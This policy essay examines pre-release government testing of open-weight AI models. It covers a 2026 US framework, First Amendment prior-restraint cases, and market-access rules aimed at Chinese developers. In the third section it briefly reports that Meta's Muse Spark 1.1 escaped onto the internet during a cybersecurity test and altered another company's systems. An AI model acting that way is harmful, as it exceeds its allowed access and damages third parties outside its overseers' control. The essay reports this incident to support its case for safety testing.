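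### The August 2026 framework

In August 2026, the US government adopted a voluntary testing programme for closed models. Companies can submit a model before release, and the government reviews it on agreed security terms. The White House does not plan to publish the framework's text. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the text explicitly says that nothing in the framework restricts open models once developers have released them.

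Read literally, that clause concerns models that are already public, so a test before publication would not contradict it. In practice, the administration left out open models altogether. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that a programme built on cooperation was never the right tool for K3 or Qwen. That is a fair reason to leave out Chinese models, but it does not explain the exemption for American ones, whose developers have the same reasons to cooperate as OpenAI or Anthropic.

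The exemption also covers the wrong models, since nobody can withdraw an open model after release. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark. During a cybersecurity test, the closed version 1.1 got onto the internet through a configuration error and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, which the framework would apparently not cover.

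Testing an open model before publication is more useful if testers first remove its safeguards, since anyone can remove them afterwards. Testers can then find out whether the model is dangerous without its safeguards, and if it isn't, their later removal is not a concern. This answers critics who say that testing open models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy gives a weaker answer, that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, but closed developers can stop much of that.

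### If weights are speech

In the United States, a law that makes people wait for official permission to publish may be a prior restraint, which courts treat with great suspicion. The law is unsettled on whether this applies to model weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights function mainly as instructions for machines, unlike source code, which programmers also use to express ideas to each other. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likewise concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An article in Lawfare argues instead that language models have a clear claim to protection as pure speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position. It accepts that some laws on weights could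 be unconstitutional, but not that safety laws are unconstitutional as a class.

Vagle advises legislators to build in the protections regardless, and the main ones come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors, who conceded that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the procedure lacked adequate protections. It held that the censor must either grant the licence or go to court within a short period fixed by law, and that the court must rule promptly. In the one reported Maryland case that showed how long an appeal took, the first ruling came after four months and the final one after six.

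The Supreme Court set time limits for "promptly" in *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), which concerned obscene pictures seized by customs officers. It read the law as giving the government 14 days to start a court case and the court 60 days to finish it. For the schedule above to follow this pattern, the agency would have to ask a judge after the first 14 days for permission to continue the wait, instead of deciding on the full assessment by itself. The remaining 51 days would then fit within the court's 60.

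The closest precedent for software is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to post encryption code online, which required an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, partly because it had no firm deadline and no court review. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. The panel's reasoning is therefore not binding, but open-ended export licensing of model weights could face the same objections.

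Courts might accept a simpler procedure if the test has nothing to do with what a model says. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court did not require the *Freedman* protections for permits to hold large events in a park, because officials did not consider the content of the speech. A test of whether a model can break into a network may qualify for the simpler procedure, but a test of its political opinions would not. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* would include "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary" in the standards, and CAISI already measures something close to it. Congress could let CAISI keep publishing those results but should exclude them from any decision on whether a developer may publish a model.

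The same problem would arise with foreign models. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, also from 1965, the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred the post office from delivering communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. If weights are speech, American companies could argue that they have a right to receive Moonshot's weights.

### Developers who ignore the wait

The United States could require Meta to wait before publishing a model, but it could not require this of Chinese companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek. If it restricted only models that it had tested, those companies would have a reason to publish on launch day, before the tests could be done.

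Restricting market access can reverse this incentive. Suppose no American host or repository may offer a highly capable model until testers have had its weights for 14 days. A Chinese developer that submits the weights two weeks before launch can reach American customers on the first day, while one that publishes without warning has to wait two weeks. This could matter to Moonshot, because K3 is too large for most customers to run themselves. K3's licence also requires companies that sell access to it and have over $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. The law could require proof of testing before the larger American hosts sign that agreement.

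MacCarthy thinks such rules would push dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies would find them no more attractive than stolen credit cards. He compares the rules to gun laws, which reduce harm even though criminals break them. The comparison works for a model that needs rented servers, but less well for one that a group could download from a Chinese repository and run on a laptop.

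Only other governments can close that gap. Amodei writes that testing would have to be global and include China to be effective. He believes limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too. MacCarthy wanted to start with the AI safety talks the two countries had planned for September 2026. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* goes further and proposes that a neutral international agency run the tests and that all governments accept its results.

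Joint testing among allies is easier to arrange. The United States and nine other governments, including Britain, already share testing methods through an international network, and *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes turning this into standing joint assessments. With more laboratories, they could test for biological and hacking risks in the same week, and the Chinese government would find it harder to dismiss the results as American protectionism. They could also apply the same wait to hosts in their own countries, so that a developer who skipped it would lose access to ten markets instead of one for two weeks.
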